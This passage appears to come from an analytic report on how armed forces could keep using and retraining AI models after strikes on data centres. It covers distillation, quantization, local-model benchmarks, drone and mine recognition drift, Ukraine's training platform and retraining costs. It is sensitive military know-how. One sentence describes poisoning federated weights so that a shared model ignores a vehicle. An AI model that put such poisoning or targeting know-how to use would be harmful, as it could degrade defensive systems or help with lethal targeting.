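Here yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and p_S(yₜ) is the probability the student assigned to that token. The loss would be zero if the student assigned probability 1 to every token the teacher generated.

This version uses only the words the teacher chose. Another version uses the teacher's probabilities for all the words it might have chosen, p_T, and lowers

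L = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The convoy is heading", and the teacher gives north 60 per cent, east 30 and south 10, while the student gives 40, 40 and 20. The loss at that position is about 0.09. From the saved answer alone, the student would learn only that the next word was "north". From the probabilities, it also learns that east was plausible and south unlikely.

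Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how the company distilled a model with about 30 billion weights from a larger one, Muse Spark. While training Muse Spark, Meta saved its scores for the 256 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 202,000. The smaller model learned from these scores for the first 95 per cent of its initial training, and from the actual text for the rest to correct for the missing tokens. In a later stage, the smaller model wrote its own answers and Muse Spark scored each token, so that the smaller model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

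Developers who lost the teacher in a strike could still train a student if they had saved the teacher's answers or scores and had enough chips left, but the later stage needs the teacher running. Meta's route also takes a lot of computing, because it trains the student from the beginning. DeepSeek's R1 family, released in January 2025, showed that reasoning written out by a large model could improve students with as few as 1.5 billion weights. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, these students did much better than models of the same size trained from scratch.

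If an attack destroyed every copy of the teacher model's weights, developers could extract nothing further from it. An army that had used the model only through a vendor's service would never have had the weights, though it might have saved some answers. To guard against this loss, somebody has to store a copy of the weights far from the data centre before the attack, or finish a smaller model and put it on the machines that will need it. Either precaution costs little compared with training the teacher.

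### Quantization

Quantization also needs the original weights, but not a new training run. Developers usually start with 16 bits for each weight. To store a group of weights in 4 bits each, the software finds the largest weight in the group, chooses a step size s, and replaces every weight w with a whole number:

q = round(w / s)

The machine later uses the step s times the stored integer q in place of the original weight w. If the largest weight in the group is 0.35, dividing it by a step of 0.05 gives 7, which fits in 4 bits. A weight of 0.12 rounds to 2, which the machine reads as 0.10. These small errors occur in billions of weights, so it isn't obvious in advance that the model will still work.

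Meta's results suggest that a model usually performs about as well when its weights are stored in fewer bits. Meta stored the weights in the less sensitive parts of Muse Glimmer in 4 bits each and the others in 5 or 6, which cut the language model's weights from 55.7 to about 20 gigabytes. The average score on 15 tests fell from 75.7 to 75.6 per cent. A smaller version scored 74.8. These are Meta's own figures, but it published the weights, so others can check the results.

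### Memory and speed

The memory that the weights need, in bytes, is

M = P × b / 8

where P is the number of weights and b is the number of bits for each. A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits needs 3.5 gigabytes, and an open model with 1.05 trillion weights needs 525. One of the eight-chip H800 servers from the previous section can hold the larger model with 115 gigabytes to spare.

Models labeled "4-bit" often average more than four bits per weight, because developers keep the sensitive parts at higher precision. Muse Glimmer averages about 5.65 bits. At that precision, the trillion-weight model would need about 740 gigabytes, which is too much for the H800 server but would fit on one with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips.

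| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | A machine with enough room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4 | 3.5 GB | Laptop with an 8 GB graphics card |
| Muse Glimmer (language part, 27.8 billion) | 5.65 | 19.7 GB | Desktop with a 32 GB gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b (120 billion) | 4 | 60 GB | Apple computer with 128 GB of shared memory |
| 1.05 trillion weights | 4 | 525 GB | Server with eight H800 chips (640 GB) |
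| 1.05 trillion weights | 5.65 | 740 GB | Server with eight H200 chips (about 1,130 GB) |

The machine also needs working memory to store intermediate results for the tokens the model has read. In Muse Glimmer, these take about one kilobyte per token in each of 52 layers. A text of 128,000 tokens, or about 180 pages, would therefore take 6.8 gigabytes, but most layers keep results for only the last 2,048 tokens, which reduces the total to about 2 gigabytes. Without another memory-saving feature of the design, the 6.8 gigabytes would have been 16 times as large, or about 109 gigabytes. Small models that can read long documents depend on such savings as much as on quantization.

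Speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to read every weight the model uses for each token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads up to 546 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 27 tokens a second with a 20-gigabyte model that uses all its weights for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights each time. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion weights but uses about 12.9 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 23.5 gigabytes of memory, but the chip reads only about 6.5 gigabytes for each token, so the M4 Max could write up to about 85 tokens a second.

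*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports measured speeds for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes offline models for military use. The table combines these speeds with the paper's assumptions about workload. To answer a question with supporting documents, the model is assumed to read 10,890 tokens and write 2,625. For an agent's task, it is assumed to read about 628,000 tokens and write about 21,900 over 15 calls.

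| Machine | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | One question | One agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds | 10 minutes |
| MacBook Air (M3) | 365 | 23 | 2.4 minutes | 45 minutes |

The agent times are rough, because a program that reused earlier results between calls would be faster and very long inputs would slow the machine down. The gaming card, running a much smaller model, was faster than OpenAI's hosted GPT-5, which wrote 155 tokens a second at the time. Officers could tolerate the thin laptop's speed for answering questions, but hardly for running agents.

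A model runs much more slowly if it doesn't fit in the memory of the machine's graphics card. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, ran models on a laptop whose card had 8 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion weights fitted and took about 3 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question. One with 14 billion did not fit and took about 43 seconds, because the laptop kept moving data between its main memory and the card. A unit that chose its fallback model without checking the memory on its machines could find it too slow to use.

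### How much ability small models keep

Developers of distilled models rarely publish a fair comparison with the teacher. Meta compares Muse Glimmer with two other open models of similar size but not with its teacher, Muse Spark, so the paper doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability Muse Glimmer kept. Comparisons between unrelated large and small models are a reasonable second best.

The largest study is by Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 local models and three hosted ones, and counted how many each answered successfully. Larger local models did better, but with diminishing returns. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights succeeded on 49.6 per cent of the questions, the one with 8 billion on 57.5 per cent, and the one with 14 billion on 60 per cent. The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b,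 reached 71.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the best local model of 2023.

The study's headline figure, that local models can handle 88.7 per cent of the questions, is higher because it uses the best local model for each question. A headquarters wouldn't know in advance which model would be right, so 71.3 per cent is closer to what it could expect from one. On ordinary chat, a local answer counted as a success if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, itself an open model, which is a lower standard than matching the best hosted models. On graduate-level science questions, which had known answers, the best local model got 51.5 per cent right, compared with 66.5 per cent for the hosted models when the study used the best of them for each question.

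These were all single questions. Jack Clark compares them in *Import AI 435* to "retail use", such as asking a search engine about the weather, and contrasts this with heavy users, who go back and forth with a model on complicated problems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that smaller tests with several turns showed similar patterns. Intelligence staff would often work like Clark's heavy users.

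*AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion weights on 30 tool-use tasks, from following an instruction to planning over many steps. The best open model matched GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 did better on long planning tasks that required keeping track of constraints, but neither model was reliable on them. Hosted models have improved since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the gap in planning may now be larger.

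Muse Glimmer also scores much higher on some kinds of work than others. It got 94.7 per cent on a 2026 mathematics competition for school students and 83.5 per cent on difficult science questions, but 51.7 per cent on tasks at a computer's command line and 23.5 per cent on a simulated banking job. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They are consistent with the finding in *AgenticQwen* (2026), a project to train small models for industrial use, that tasks requiring a long search can overflow the context limits of models with 8 and 30 billion weights.

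Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent for each step, it finishes a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time, and at 97 per cent, only 22 per cent of the time. Two models with these success rates would look almost level on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the true difference on long tasks is probably smaller.

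The software around a model can widen the gap. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five programs that let models use tools, with models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. Two of the programs were products built for strong models, and they need the model to write its commands in exactly the right form. Small models often fail to do this, and the failures "are not always visible". An army that put a small model into software built for a large one might therefore get a wrong result with no warning. Testing the two together beforehand would be better than relying on the small model's benchmark scores.

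Even for simple questions, which model does better can depend on the measure. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a test of offline models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. A model with 3 billion weights included the correct answer in its reply as often as one with 7 billion, and used less than half the time and energy. But the larger model's replies matched the correct answers more closely overall. The smaller model might therefore be more acceptable to an analyst with time to check its replies than to a medic under fire.

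### How far open models lag

The research institute Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of these open models are too large for a laptop, so the figures apply to a headquarters with a server like those in the memory table.

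The lag is longer on a single gaming card. Epoch's August 2025 analysis, copied on Longterm Wiki, found that one card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives 6 to 7 months for cyber operations in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of spatial understanding that uses photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train on. Applied to Epoch's average, this would give seven or eight months. The post adds that private tests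 might exaggerate the gap because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability while the best models are improving quickly. yaroslavvb (2026) reports in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of ability, equal to a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, are more impressed by the recent open models. They write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

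How much ability an army would lose by switching to an open model depends on the model it was using before the strike. As noted earlier, approval to run a system on the Pentagon's networks can take up to 18 months. A unit whose approved model is a year old might lose nothing by switching to the best current open model, if that model were already approved. A unit that gets new commercial models on the day of release would fall back by roughly the full lag between open and commercial models.

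The best open models may also come from a rival country. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 at 150, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. American commanders would probably be reluctant to put Chinese weights on classified networks, a difficulty Chinese forces would not have. An American force limited to gpt-oss-120b would fall back much further than four months.

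### Offline models built for armed forces

The best-documented military examples are small trials. No scores seem to be public for the two offline systems mentioned earlier, Google's appliance and Norinco's vehicle with DeepSeek software.

Dantas and colleagues built an assistant for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and command posts from photographs. The software keeps the force's manuals in a database on the same machine as the model, so it works offline once the manuals are loaded. When an analyst asks a question, it finds the relevant passages, gives them to the model and shows which page each answer came from.

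Four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of radio waves and antennas, with the manual open. Three got all ten right and one got eight, an average of 9.5, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also gave reasons, which an analyst needs in order to check the answers, it took 20.3 minutes. A 14-billion-weight student from DeepSeek's R1 family also got eight, but took 38 minutes with reasons. The 8-billion-weight model that fitted on the card got five with reasons and seven without.

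The study shows that a fairly ordinary laptop can do this job without a data centre, and that the model small enough to run quickly made more mistakes. It used ten questions, far too few to rank models, and didn't include a hosted model.

EdgeRunner's evidence is more extensive but less open. The company trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million records from military documents, then compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. It ran each set at three levels of reasoning effort, for 12 comparisons in all. EdgeRunner's model was significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven counted as ties. FitzGerald and colleagues say that in wartime a data centre, or the network that leads to it, can be destroyed.

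Some of those ties are weak evidence of equal performance. On the 142 cyber questions, EdgeRunner's model made about 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at the middle setting, but the result counted as a tie because the set was so small. The result on general knowledge is more convincing, since that set has 5,000 questions and the smaller model made 5 per cent fewer errors at the same setting. But on the medical questions, where mistakes could kill someone, it made about 70 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at the highest setting.

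The method also favoured the smaller model. Most of the questions came from official publications, by a process similar to the one that produced its training data, though the company removed overlapping questions. GPT-5 seems to have answered without the documents, though a real headquarters would probably supply them. Another language model marked the answers. The company keeps the questions secret for security reasons but offers to let American service members and officials audit them. No independent evaluation of this model or the Brazilian assistant seems to be public.

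### Replacing the hosted model, task by task

| Task | How well a local model could take over | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from manuals | Almost fully, if the manuals are on the machine | Some accuracy, most of it on the smallest models |
| Drafting letters, forms and routine orders | Almost fully | Speed on older laptops |
| Translating, sorting and summarising reports | Largely | Quality on technical subjects |
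| Short jobs with tools, such as checking stocks and filling in a request | Largely, after testing with the same software | Some errors that nobody notices |
| Cyber operations | Partly, on a server | Perhaps half a year of progress |
| Planning over many steps, or searching a very large archive | Partly at best | Reliability, and access to the archive if it was in the destroyed building |

These judgements rest on general tests, because nobody has published a trial in which a headquarters lost its hosted model and switched to a local one. They also assume that reports still reach the headquarters. They don't cover recognising objects in images, which small specialised models already do on drones.

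About 18 of the gaming cards, running a local model all day, could read Maven's 6 million pages a day and write a 50-token summary of each. This assumes 700 tokens a page and the speeds measured for the card, at which each page takes about a quarter of a second. Several headquarters could divide the pages among them, and 18 desktop computers would be much harder for an attacker to locate than a data centre.

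A weaker model would do more harm in the later steps, when staff use the summaries to decide what to strike. A summary that leaves out the one sentence about a school next to a depot looks as complete as a good one. Staff who had used the hosted model for months would have some idea of when to distrust it, but unless they had practised with the local model, they would have to learn where it tends to fail during the war. The Brazilian team's analysts have already written a target report by hand, and the team plans to have them repeat the task with the offline assistant and compare the workload. If it also counted mistakes and added a group using a hosted model, the results would show how much worse a headquarters does on a real staff task when it switches to the local model.

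## How fast fielded models go out of date and what it takes to retrain them

The models already on a force's drones, forward nodes and local servers would survive the loss of its training clusters, but the battlefield would keep changing. How much this matters depends on how fast it changes and whether the force can retrain its models without those clusters.

A recognition model is tied to the heights, cameras and weather in its training pictures, as well as to the look of the targets. A simple formula gives a feel for model drift, the loss of accuracy as these things change:

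A = (1 − s) × a₁ + s × a₂

Here A is the model's overall accuracy, s is the share of targets that have changed since training, a₁ is its accuracy on familiar targets and a₂ is its accuracy on changed ones. Suppose a₁ is 80 per cent, a₂ is 30 per cent, and a tenth of the remaining familiar targets change each month. Overall accuracy then falls to 75 per cent after one month, 66 after three, 57 after six and 44 after a year.

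Those inputs are invented because no army seems to have published monthly figures. Ukraine could easily produce such figures by running last year's models on this year's footage.

The best-known measured drop in accuracy was sudden. Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time and Project Maven's software about 60 per cent. In snow, the software's figure dropped below 30 per cent. In the formula, a snowfall raises s to nearly 1 overnight, whereas an enemy who repaints one vehicle at a time raises it slowly. The Maven figures are old, and the Pentagon has since had two more winters to collect pictures of snow, but they show that a model can lose half its accuracy without any action by the enemy.

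### Changes that need a new model and changes that don't

Some military AI systems become less effective because their radios, maps or tactics are out of date, even when their models are not. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone, the X2, whose radio used fixed frequencies. Russian jamming shortened its range and cut its links, which retraining its recognition software would not have fixed. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and the company developed a new drone that resists jamming, according to CSIS.

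| Change | What the force has to renew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New type of vehicle or aircraft | The recognition model | A Russian drone with an unfamiliar engine sound |
| Nets, paint or decoys | The recognition model, using pictures of disguised and fake targets | Inflatable tanks |
| Snow, fog or darkness | The model, or the sensor | Maven in snow |
| A different camera or flying height | The model | Footage from high reconnaissance drones, which suits low attack drones poorly |
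| Jamming of a fixed frequency | The radio | Skydio's X2 |
| Ground that no longer matches stored images | The map | Long-range drones that navigate by camera |
| Enemy vehicles that stop using the roads | Tactics and sensors, then the model | Ukraine's roadside cameras in 2022 |

Early in the full-scale invasion, a volunteer team called Avengers trained models to track Russian columns using footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian highways. When the Russians retreated from the north, few columns drove past the cameras, so the models lost most of their use, although they could still recognise a tank. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes, so it needed new models.

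Jamming has also led Ukraine and Russia to change their equipment in different ways. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how Ukraine answered Russian jamming in 2024 with "pixel-lock", a form of terminal guidance. Russia regained the advantage in 2025 with fibre-optic cables.

Pixel-lock should also go out of date more slowly than recognition. The software scores patches in later frames by how likely they are to show the same thing as the patch the operator marked. It doesn't have to recognize a tank, so new paint matters little as long as the target looks the same from one frame to the next. More expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s. A force that could no longer retrain its models would do well to have operators pick targets and software like this follow them.

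### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the best-documented attempt to correct fielded models faster. Its models look for mines in sonar and camera data from underwater drones. Domino Data Lab's platform lets the Navy see how well each model does in the field, find its failures and send out corrections.

The claimed cuts in the time needed to update the Navy's target recognition models for underwater drones are large, but the figures vary by source. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy showed a 97 per cent cut in update time at an exercise in the autumn of 2023, from six months to a few days (about five and a half, going by the percentage). Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* gives a drop from 12 months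 to 6 days for retraining and from 6 months to 6 days for deployment. A *Case Study* of the same project gives two weeks for each.

All these figures come from the vendor or the officials who ran the project. They agree that update times fell from months to days or weeks, which is probably right. None shows how much accuracy the models had lost before an update or regained after it, so AMMO is evidence of how fast models can be updated but not of how fast they go out of date.

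The old delay in updating the Lionfish, an underwater drone, had little to do with computing power. Operators took the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later, according to a Pentagon official cited in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024).

The Navy has kept funding the project. It awarded Domino $16.5 million in April 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and a contract worth up to $99.7 million in 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, says in ARY News' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". He gave this as a hypothetical example.

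AMMO's weak point in a war would be its cloud hosting. The *Case Study* says the software runs in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for American government work. A strike on a training campus would not affect AMMO, but a strike on the GovCloud sites could stop the updates until the Navy moved the platform. A Navy slide by Captain Cameron Chen divides the project between a cloud environment and a forward base, and seems to put some retraining at the base. If so, the Navy could keep updating models there without the cloud.

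### Ukraine's training loop

Ukraine has the largest known system for retraining military models during a war. It starts with drone footage, most of which passes through Delta, Ukraine's command network. Volunteers and company staff label the objects in the footage with help from software, following rules on resolution, season and other matters. Volunteers also search Telegram for pictures of Russian vehicles.

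The Avengers team, now part of the defence ministry's Delta project, keeps a separate set of images for testing. For a given Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. None of these images appear in the training data, so a model that has only memorised its training examples can't pass the test.

In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar explains that the companies choose footage that suits their product, for example by sector of the front, flying height or type of camera, and train their models on government computers without receiving the data. They usually start from open-source vision models, which saves them the most expensive part of the work. Only the finished model leaves the government's computers, in encrypted form, and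 goes onto the drones. Footage from those drones can then become training data for the next version.

The loop has grown a good deal since Bondar described it in March 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says the platform, now called Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames and is still growing. Janes dates the announcement to 10 August 2026. The ministry used the data to train a detection system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's own figure, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not break that figure down by season or model age.

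The ministry launched a second environment, Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. Its pictures of aerial targets include thermal images and cover different kinds of weather, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Russia has started to copy the idea. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry is giving drone developers access to combat data and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is a state outlet, so the claim is hard to check, but Russia has good reason to build such a platform.

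Ukraine opened its data to allies in March 2026. According to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), Britain is inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs. They too have to train inside the secure perimeter, and Ukraine delays releasing the data to protect soldiers still at the front. Any model trained on this data therefore starts out slightly out of date, though Ukraine hasn't published the length of the delay.

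There is little public evidence on how long a full update cycle takes. The clearest case is Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples, and then updates every station remotely. Bondar also writes that engineers frequently retrain their vision models against decoys and camouflage, but does not give a specific interval.

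A strike on large training clusters would barely affect this retraining loop. Collecting data takes drones and radio links, labelling it takes people, and training takes a modest number of graphics cards. The companies already have copies of the open-source models they start from, so they would only miss out on better ones released in later years.

The data platform is a more serious weakness. Keeping the data inside one perimeter protects it from spies, but leaves the companies and allies who use it without copies. If the government keeps too few copies itself, losing one site could harm Ukraine's recognition models more than losing every frontier cluster in the world.

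### What a retraining run costs

The computing for one update is the number of images, N, times the number of passes through them, E, times the operations per image, c:

C = N × E × c

YOLOv8 Nano, the small model on Scaleout's test drone, needs about 8.7 billion operations to process an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Training on that image takes roughly three times as many, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight, so c is about 26 billion. With 10,000 images and 100 passes through them, C is 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

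A top gaming card can in theory do about 100 trillion operations a second. Training rarely gets close to that, partly because the computer spends time loading the images, so a cautious assumption is a tenth of that speed, or 10 trillion a second. At that rate, the update takes 2,600 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

| Job | Operations | Time on one card at 10 trillion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 10,000 images | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 43 minutes |
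| Small model, all 5 million Avengers frames | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 15 days |
| Model ten times as large, all 5 million frames | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5 months |
| Largest published estimate for a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 million years |

The last row uses Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. Developers have probably passed that figure since. The computing used to train Grok 4 would have been enough for about 19 billion small updates.

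The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. Engineers usually try several settings, and 20 attempts would take about 14 hours. The heaviest of the three recognition jobs would take a day and a half on 100 cards, which a university or a medium-sized company might own. Training could also take less time, because starting from a published model would usually require fewer than 100 passes.

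Labelling costs far more than computing. If labelling takes one minute per image, 10,000 images take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 20 people. At five dollars an hour, that costs more than $800, while the electricity for computing costs less than a dollar. Labelling the 5 million Avengers frames at one minute each would take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of work for one person. The ministry says private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset, which is plausible.

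Copying the dataset is cheap by comparison. At about a megabyte a frame, it would take up 5 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Secrecy limits the number of copies much more than cost does.

### Harder cases

Language models are much harder to renew from scratch. Grossman and Goldman write that the first stage of training, which produces a general model, needs very large infrastructure when the model has hundreds of billions of weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of that model for a particular task, needs much less. For a language model, a common estimate of the computing is

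C = 6 × P × T

where P is the number of weights and T the number of tokens in the training text. EdgeRunner fine-tuned its 20-billion-weight military model on 1.6 million records. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a record, one pass through them takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight AI chips that managed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over two days. This overstates the work, because the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

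Retraining an open model with a trillion weights takes many servers, because ordinary training stores several numbers for every weight, including the direction in which it should move. At 12 bytes a weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights would fill about 20 eight-chip H800 servers, which would also need fast links between them. Engineers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the large model and training a small add-on. That works well for teaching a format or a specialised vocabulary, but is unlikely to make the model much better at reasoning.

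Training gives a language model no information about events after its data ends, and Grossman and Goldman note that this leads to simple mistakes about current affairs. Staff can address this without retraining the model by putting the latest reports into its prompt, as the Brazilian image analysts do with their manuals. An army that uses a closed model such as Claude can do this too, but a strike on the vendor's training sites would leave it with the old version until it switched models.

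Recognition models also take a lot of computing to retrain when real pictures are scarce. If the enemy has a new armoured vehicle and analysts have only three photographs of it, developers can build a 3D model of the vehicle and render it in thousands of scenes. If each picture takes ten seconds on one card, 10,000 pictures take 28 hours, about 40 times as long as the training. A million pictures would take 116 days on one card, or just over a day on 100.

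Training a drone in a simulator to fly or choose targets can take even more computing, because the program learns by trial and error. At an assumed 1,000 frames a second, one card would need nearly 12 days to simulate a billion frames. For this kind of training, losing mid-sized clusters as well as the largest ones would start to slow an army down. Synthetic images also tend to be cleaner than real ones, so a model can learn to spot rendered tanks but miss real ones covered in mud. Developers need real images to test for this problem, but they use synthetic images because real ones are scarce.

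### Federated learning

Federated learning would let a force retrain without gathering all its data in one place. Each node trains its own copy of the model on the pictures it has and sends the changed weights to a server, or to another node that does the server's job. The server combines them in an average

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ are the weights from node k, nₖ is the number of images it trained on and n is the total. If one node trained on 3,000 images and now has a weight of 0.20, and another trained on 1,000 and has 0.40, the shared value is 0.25. The server sends the new weights back to the nodes, and they start another round.

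Sending model weights instead of footage saves a lot of bandwidth. YOLOv8 Nano has about 3.2 million weights, which take up 6.4 megabytes at 16 bits each, as much as five seconds of high-definition drone video. Fifty rounds would use as much bandwidth as about four minutes of video in each direction. The footage, which might reveal a unit's position, never leaves the node.

Labeling new data is the main obstacle to retraining in the field. A forward node may have thousands of new pictures, but somebody has to mark the tanks in them, and soldiers under fire are busy with other work. Nodes could use the old model's guesses as labels, but those would be least reliable on the new vehicles that made retraining necessary. Attack drones that are destroyed when they hit their targets can't do the training, so nodes on the ground would have to.

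Units also see different things, so a node in a forest and one in a city will change the shared weights in different ways, and the average may suit neither very well. An enemy that captured a node could use it to send weights that teach the shared model to ignore a certain vehicle. Grossman and Goldman list poisoned data among the ways to attack an opponent's models, and poisoned weights pose the same danger. Checks for unusual updates help, but they may also reject valid updates from a unit that has met something new.

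No public source seems to show an army retraining this way in combat. Storing useful images until the link returns, as in Scaleout's trial with the Swedish Air Force, is simpler. It is probably enough for most forces, provided the link does return.

### How long a frozen system stays useful

The estimates below assume that nobody updates the system at all. Losing only the largest clusters would be less severe, because a force that kept its data, labellers and a few dozen graphics cards could retrain most of the smaller models. A system counts as "useful" if a unit would still be better off with it than without it.

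| System | What would make it useless | Useful life without updates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of a target that a person has picked | A new way of hiding or stopping the attack in the last seconds | Years | Fairly firm: the technique is decades old |
| Navigation by stored images | Snow, or heavy damage to the landscape | Months | Guess |
| Recognition of ground vehicles | New types, camouflage, a change of season | Three to six months, but possibly one night if it snows | Guess, apart from snow |
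| Recognition of drones by sight or sound | New designs | One to three months | Guess |
| Mine detection | A different sea or a new type of mine | Years in the same waters, perhaps days after a move | Guess |
| Sensor fusion | New sensors that the software can't read | Years, if the detections it receives stay good | Guess from how the method works |
| Language models for reading and drafting | Work that depends on facts nobody has supplied | A year or more | Fairly firm: Pentagon approval alone can take 18 months |
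| Cyber tools | Repairs by the defender | Weeks to months | Guess |

Drone recognition models go out of date faster than other recognition models because manufacturers can change a cheap airframe or engine much faster than an army can replace its tanks. But old designs stay in use for a while, so a Zvook station that missed a new drone would still detect the familiar ones, and its operators would lose coverage one type at a time.

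The estimate for cyber tools is based on common practice in the field. Grossman and Goldman mention updating models of cyber threats daily or even hourly, and once a defender repairs a flaw, a tool that relied on it stops working against that defender. A general language model that looks for new flaws would stay useful longer, and its value would depend on how far the other side's models had moved ahead rather than on drift.

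A model that is no longer retrained can also regain accuracy when the seasons change. A vehicle detector trained on summer footage might be nearly useless in January but recover much of its accuracy in May, when the snow has gone and most of the tanks are the same ones as the year before.

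## What a strike could still deny and what it would leave for retaliation

If a rival's forces would mostly keep working after a strike, the attacker mainly gains a delay in the rival's future models. *AI Sovereignty* compares successive AI models with generations of combat aircraft, where a small modern fleet can beat a larger old one. By that comparison, the struck state would keep its current models but fall behind when others field the next generation. How much this is worth to an attacker depends on how long the delay lasts and what the struck state does with the weapons it still has.

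### How long a strike would delay new models

The estimate of one to five years quoted earlier comes from a simulation of American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. Its author began with the "effective compute" a developer would need to reach milestones such as an AI that outdoes human AI researchers. Effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is physical computing and A is the efficiency of the software. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, A doubles.

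The author took a forecast of the world's AI chips and estimated each country's share from public data on large clusters. China's share falls from about 14 per cent to about 9 per cent by the time of the strike, because the author expects tighter limits on its imported, smuggled and rented chips. In the program, software improves faster when researchers have more chips. The program then removes chips from one country's forecast and calculates how much later that country reaches each milestone.

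| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip factories | Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's computing hardly delays it. Destroying the factories gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both at once | The peak delay is not much longer, but later attacks still work |
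| Maximal | Both, then 90 per cent of new computing every month | The longest delay |

In none of these scenarios did an attack in the last year before superintelligence gain more than three years.

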